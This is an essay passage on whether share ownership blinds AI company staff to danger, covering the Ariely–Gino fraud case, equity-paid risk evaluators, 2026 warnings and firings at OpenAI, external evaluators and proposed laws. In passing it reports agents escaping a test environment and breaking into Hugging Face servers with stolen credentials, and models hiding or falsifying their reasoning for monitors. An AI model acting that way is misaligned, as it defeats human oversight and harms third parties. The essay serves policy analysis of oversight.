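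In *Inside an Academic Scandal*, Bazerman (2025) describes what he did and failed to do as evidence against the paper accumulated. The figures for how many miles insurance customers had driven looked wrong to him, and he raised concerns with his co-authors but stayed on the paper. He kept believing in the effect after other researchers had trouble reproducing it, as Ethics Unwrapped recounts, and eventually took part in six replication studies, all of which failed. In 2020 he and his colleagues published these failures and reported that the insurance customers had apparently not been divided into groups at random. By then Bazerman was inclined to retract the original paper, but he lost a vote among his co-authors, according to City Journal's *Inside an Academic Scandal*.

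The team released its data, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, used them to show that the mileage figures could not be genuine. Most people drive a moderate amount and a few drive a great deal, but the recorded distances did not follow this pattern. The journal retracted the paper that year. All the authors agree that only Ariely had direct access to the mileage spreadsheet, according to Carrier Management. He denies manipulating it and says the insurer gave him bad data.

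Data Colada also accused Gino of falsifying data in four studies, including another experiment in the same paper. Harvard investigated, held her responsible for fraud, and in May 2025 revoked her tenure and dismissed her. Gino denies wrongdoing and has sued Harvard.

Bazerman mainly cites trust. He had mentored Gino, the two couples were close friends, and they once considered building neighbouring houses. He told GBH that he had relied on colleagues to check their own contributions, and that if he had failed in his oversight, he had probably done so on "a hundred other papers" too. An essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education rejects the idea that behavioural scientists are unsuspecting victims. Its author suspects that scholars avoid confronting cheats partly because they fear the consequences for themselves and the spread of suspicion to their own research.

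Either self-interest or trust could have led Bazerman to accept a weak explanation for odd data, and by his own account he had both. He says co-authors let such problems pass partly because they want to believe an appealing result, but also because they are reluctant to harm a junior colleague's career by withdrawing from a paper. His later conduct is some evidence against self-interest as the cause, because he favoured retraction while the paper still benefited him and before anyone had publicly alleged fraud. His response to the mileage figures is also hard to call blindness in the strict sense, since he noticed that they looked wrong and said so.

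Bazerman reports that he never had the raw data that Gino supplied for the 2009, 2010 and 2011 papers. Someone with no stake in the results who had the same habit of leaving data to a trusted colleague would also have missed any problem in it.

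## What the idea explains about oversight inside AI companies

Many of the people who check AI models for danger own shares in the company that makes them. Adam Scholl objected to this in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that nearly all staff at AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay in shares, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn of danger could lose a lot of money by doing so. A commenter on the post said a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI company earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares.

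Some of these shares now have a public price. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A safety researcher there can see the price move after news about a model, which makes her stake more vivid if she keeps her shares. Once any restrictions on employees' sales have ended, she can also sell them, and then she has less to lose than someone whose shares have no ready buyer.

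### Who stands to lose what

A safety researcher depends more on her employer financially than an auditor does on any one client, because her salary and shares both come from the same company, while the auditor usually has other clients. But an AI company has its own reasons to find out whether a model is dangerous, since an accident could bring lawsuits and drive customers away, whereas an auditor's client may want to look good to investors. A large enough disaster would also harm the researcher herself. These are reasons for candour, though she may worry less about a distant disaster than about a fall in the share price next week.

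She also works with fewer rules than an auditor. AI companies have little agreement on which test result makes a model too dangerous to release, and the experiments found bias on unclear questions like this.

The comparison with an auditor mostly fails for the executives who approve releases. A chief executive's job is to weigh safety against revenue and competition rather than to judge impartially, which makes her more like Enron's managers than like its auditor, Andersen. Her shares in the company could still affect how she interprets warnings from her staff.

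External evaluators, which test an AI company's models or review its safety claims, come closest to the auditor. One of them, the nonprofit METR, investigated a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself had brought METR in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

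An external evaluator needs the AI company's cooperation to see anything useful, so even one that charges no fee may fear that it won't be invited back if its findings are harsh. It also has less leverage than a financial auditor. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign causes it serious trouble, but no US federal law requires an AI company to have an external evaluator.

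### What staff noticed in 2026

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard. The employees' warning runs against what motivated blindness would suggest, which is that employees with shares should be among the last to raise problems.

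By November the worry had spread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. These people said some employees thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. They also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

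Jacob Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic by resigning after four months, two months before they would have vested. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was warning about the technology and what companies might do later, not reporting misconduct. His testimony doesn't show that his unvested shares had kept him from noticing misconduct, because on that reasoning any testimony would confirm the theory. He also kept a financial stake in the industry, since he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

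Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had sacrificed more. According to *OpenAI exodus* (2024), he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement never to criticise the company.

These people saw the danger even though they had much to lose, which is evidence against motivated blindness among them. It is weak evidence about their colleagues, because a reporter looking for worried insiders will find them, while someone who read the same test results and noticed nothing would have nothing to report. Two dozen sources are also a small fraction of the thousands of people these companies employ. The record of 2026 rules out the strong claim that having a stake makes staff blind to danger, but not the weaker claim that it makes some of them slower to see it.

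### What the executives did with the warnings

Two people had described the problem in emails to OpenAI executives, so those executives cannot have literally failed to notice it. The Andersen partners who heard Carl Bass's objections were in a similar position. The emails as reported are consistent with two explanations. The executives may have sincerely thought the risk was small, and a release date may have made that easier to believe, or they may have understood the risk and accepted it.

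The employees asked for closer monitoring, and a company that does not monitor its models will not learn what they are doing. The executives' refusal was wilful ignorance if they suspected that monitoring would turn up something unwelcome, and neglect if they only wanted to save time.

Several employees told Axios they felt that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, which is close to blindness. Researchers also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That requires knowing about the risk, so the two complaints do not fit together easily. Changing who briefs the executives might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

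The leaders acknowledge the general danger in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That was eleven days after the listing, when a delay could have hurt the share price. However, a leader can be frank about the industry's risks and too lenient about one of her own company's models, and public statements cannot show whether that is happening.

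### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

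OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In its public statement, it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

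The three gave their side in a letter published on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said the company had told him, verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

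Outsiders cannot settle this dispute while the company withholds its evidence. Companies have legitimate secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them like anyone else. But the three did not fail to see a problem on either side's account. Their case is about the consequences of speaking, or of speaking to the wrong people. A colleague who concludes that contact with evaluators is dangerous will keep quiet about things she sees. The letter described current employees as "afraid to speak". If that is right, executives will hear less in future and may miss problems for a reason unrelated to their own shares.

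OpenAI has also been slow to tell outsiders about problems. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three writers have worked inside an AI company or help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Delays like these are also different from motivated blindness, because a company that delays disclosing an incident it knows about is withholding information rather than failing to see it.

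### Selection as a rival explanation

No published survey or experiment appears to compare how AI company staff and outsiders judge the same evidence of risk. Even if one found that staff were less worried, owning shares in the company might not be the cause. People who think the work too dangerous tend not to apply, and some who come to think so leave, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried and half of those 30 resign. The proportion who are worried then falls from 30% to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind.

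Selection can also work the other way, since a company known for caution may attract people who worry more than most. A study could separate the two explanations by giving evaluators the same test results and randomly varying whether they hold shares, much as Moore and colleagues varied the auditors' clients. It could also ask employees for their estimates before and after their shares vest, though those who know the vesting date may have adjusted their views long before.

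Selection is one of several reasons a company of responsible people can act irresponsibly. Recruiters may favour candidates who "fit the culture" and unintentionally hire people who rarely object. Managers may divide information among teams so that nobody sees the whole risk. An employee who refuses to work on a dangerous project may expect the company to replace her with someone less careful, so she stays, and each of her colleagues reasons the same way. Many also believe that a rival would do worse with the same technology. This belief may be true, but it is convenient for anyone who holds shares. Coxon described a similar belief at Anthropic, where he sometimes sensed an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead.

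One weakness of the argument is that a critic who fails to find one mechanism can always propose a subtler one, and can end up finding fault with a company that has none. The argument also leaves out the cost of replacing skilled staff, which gives objectors some power, especially if several act together. But if it is even partly right, removing each employee's bias would not be enough to make the company careful.

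### Paying evaluators in cash

Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. The main objection in the comments on his post was that shares make an evaluator's warning more credible, because colleagues know that the evaluator loses money by speaking up and are more willing to listen to someone who is clearly one of them. Another participant replied that a company should act on risk estimates according to rules set in advance, and that its risk management is already broken if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. The person who had raised the objection agreed, but did not expect real companies to work that well. Despite their objection, they still favoured cash.

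Whether companies should pay evaluators in cash or shares depends on where oversight usually fails. If owning shares keeps an evaluator from noticing danger, cash is better, since she can't warn about a danger she hasn't noticed. If she notices but her superiors dismiss her, she needs credibility, and shares can provide it because her warning then costs her money. In the known cases from 2026, superiors mostly dismissed dangers that evaluators had noticed, though cases where evaluators missed the danger would be much harder to find.

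Cost is a lesser obstacle. The commenter who estimated staff pay reckoned that replacing a thousand employees' shares would take an extra $600 million a year in cash, but others pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. If the company replaced only the evaluators' shares, it would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into a job with different pay. The executives who make the final decision would presumably keep their shares.

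Paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares removes one of her stakes in the company but leaves others. She still depends on the company for her salary and still belongs to it, and belonging was enough to bias agents paid a flat fee in the E-Settle experiments. An easier measure would be to publish how many shares each evaluator owns, but that would only disclose the conflict, and disclosure made advisers' advice worse in several of the experiments that tested it.

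### Protecting people who speak

Whistleblower laws make it less risky for employees to report wrongdoing, but they don't remove employees' stake in not seeing it. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public in an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

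California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, partly addressed this. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The list does not include private evaluators, so the law may not protect the kind of contact Korbak says he lost his job over.

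### Evaluators from outside

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control over advanced models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

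The external evaluator is not an employee, and the board committee gives her someone to report to besides the executives. But if the company chooses her and can drop her, she has an incentive to overlook its wrongdoing, as an auditor does with a client. Altman had said earlier that month that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. That access would let them see much more, but it might also bring them closer to the company they are judging.

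Anthropic's draft bill for Congress, which Politico obtained in October, addresses how evaluators are paid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the most serious kinds would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

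A ban on results-based pay removes the crudest incentive, but the evaluator still hopes the company will hire her again. Random assignment and central payment, as in Gujarat, would deal with that. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates attacked other parts of it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft read as though the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns.

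The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It comes closest of these proposals to removing the stake, provided the government pays the evaluators and bars them from owning shares in the companies. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties without the developers intending it, so overlooking a danger would cost the company more. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years might still come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. The government could reduce that risk by moving them between companies and restricting whom they may work for afterwards.
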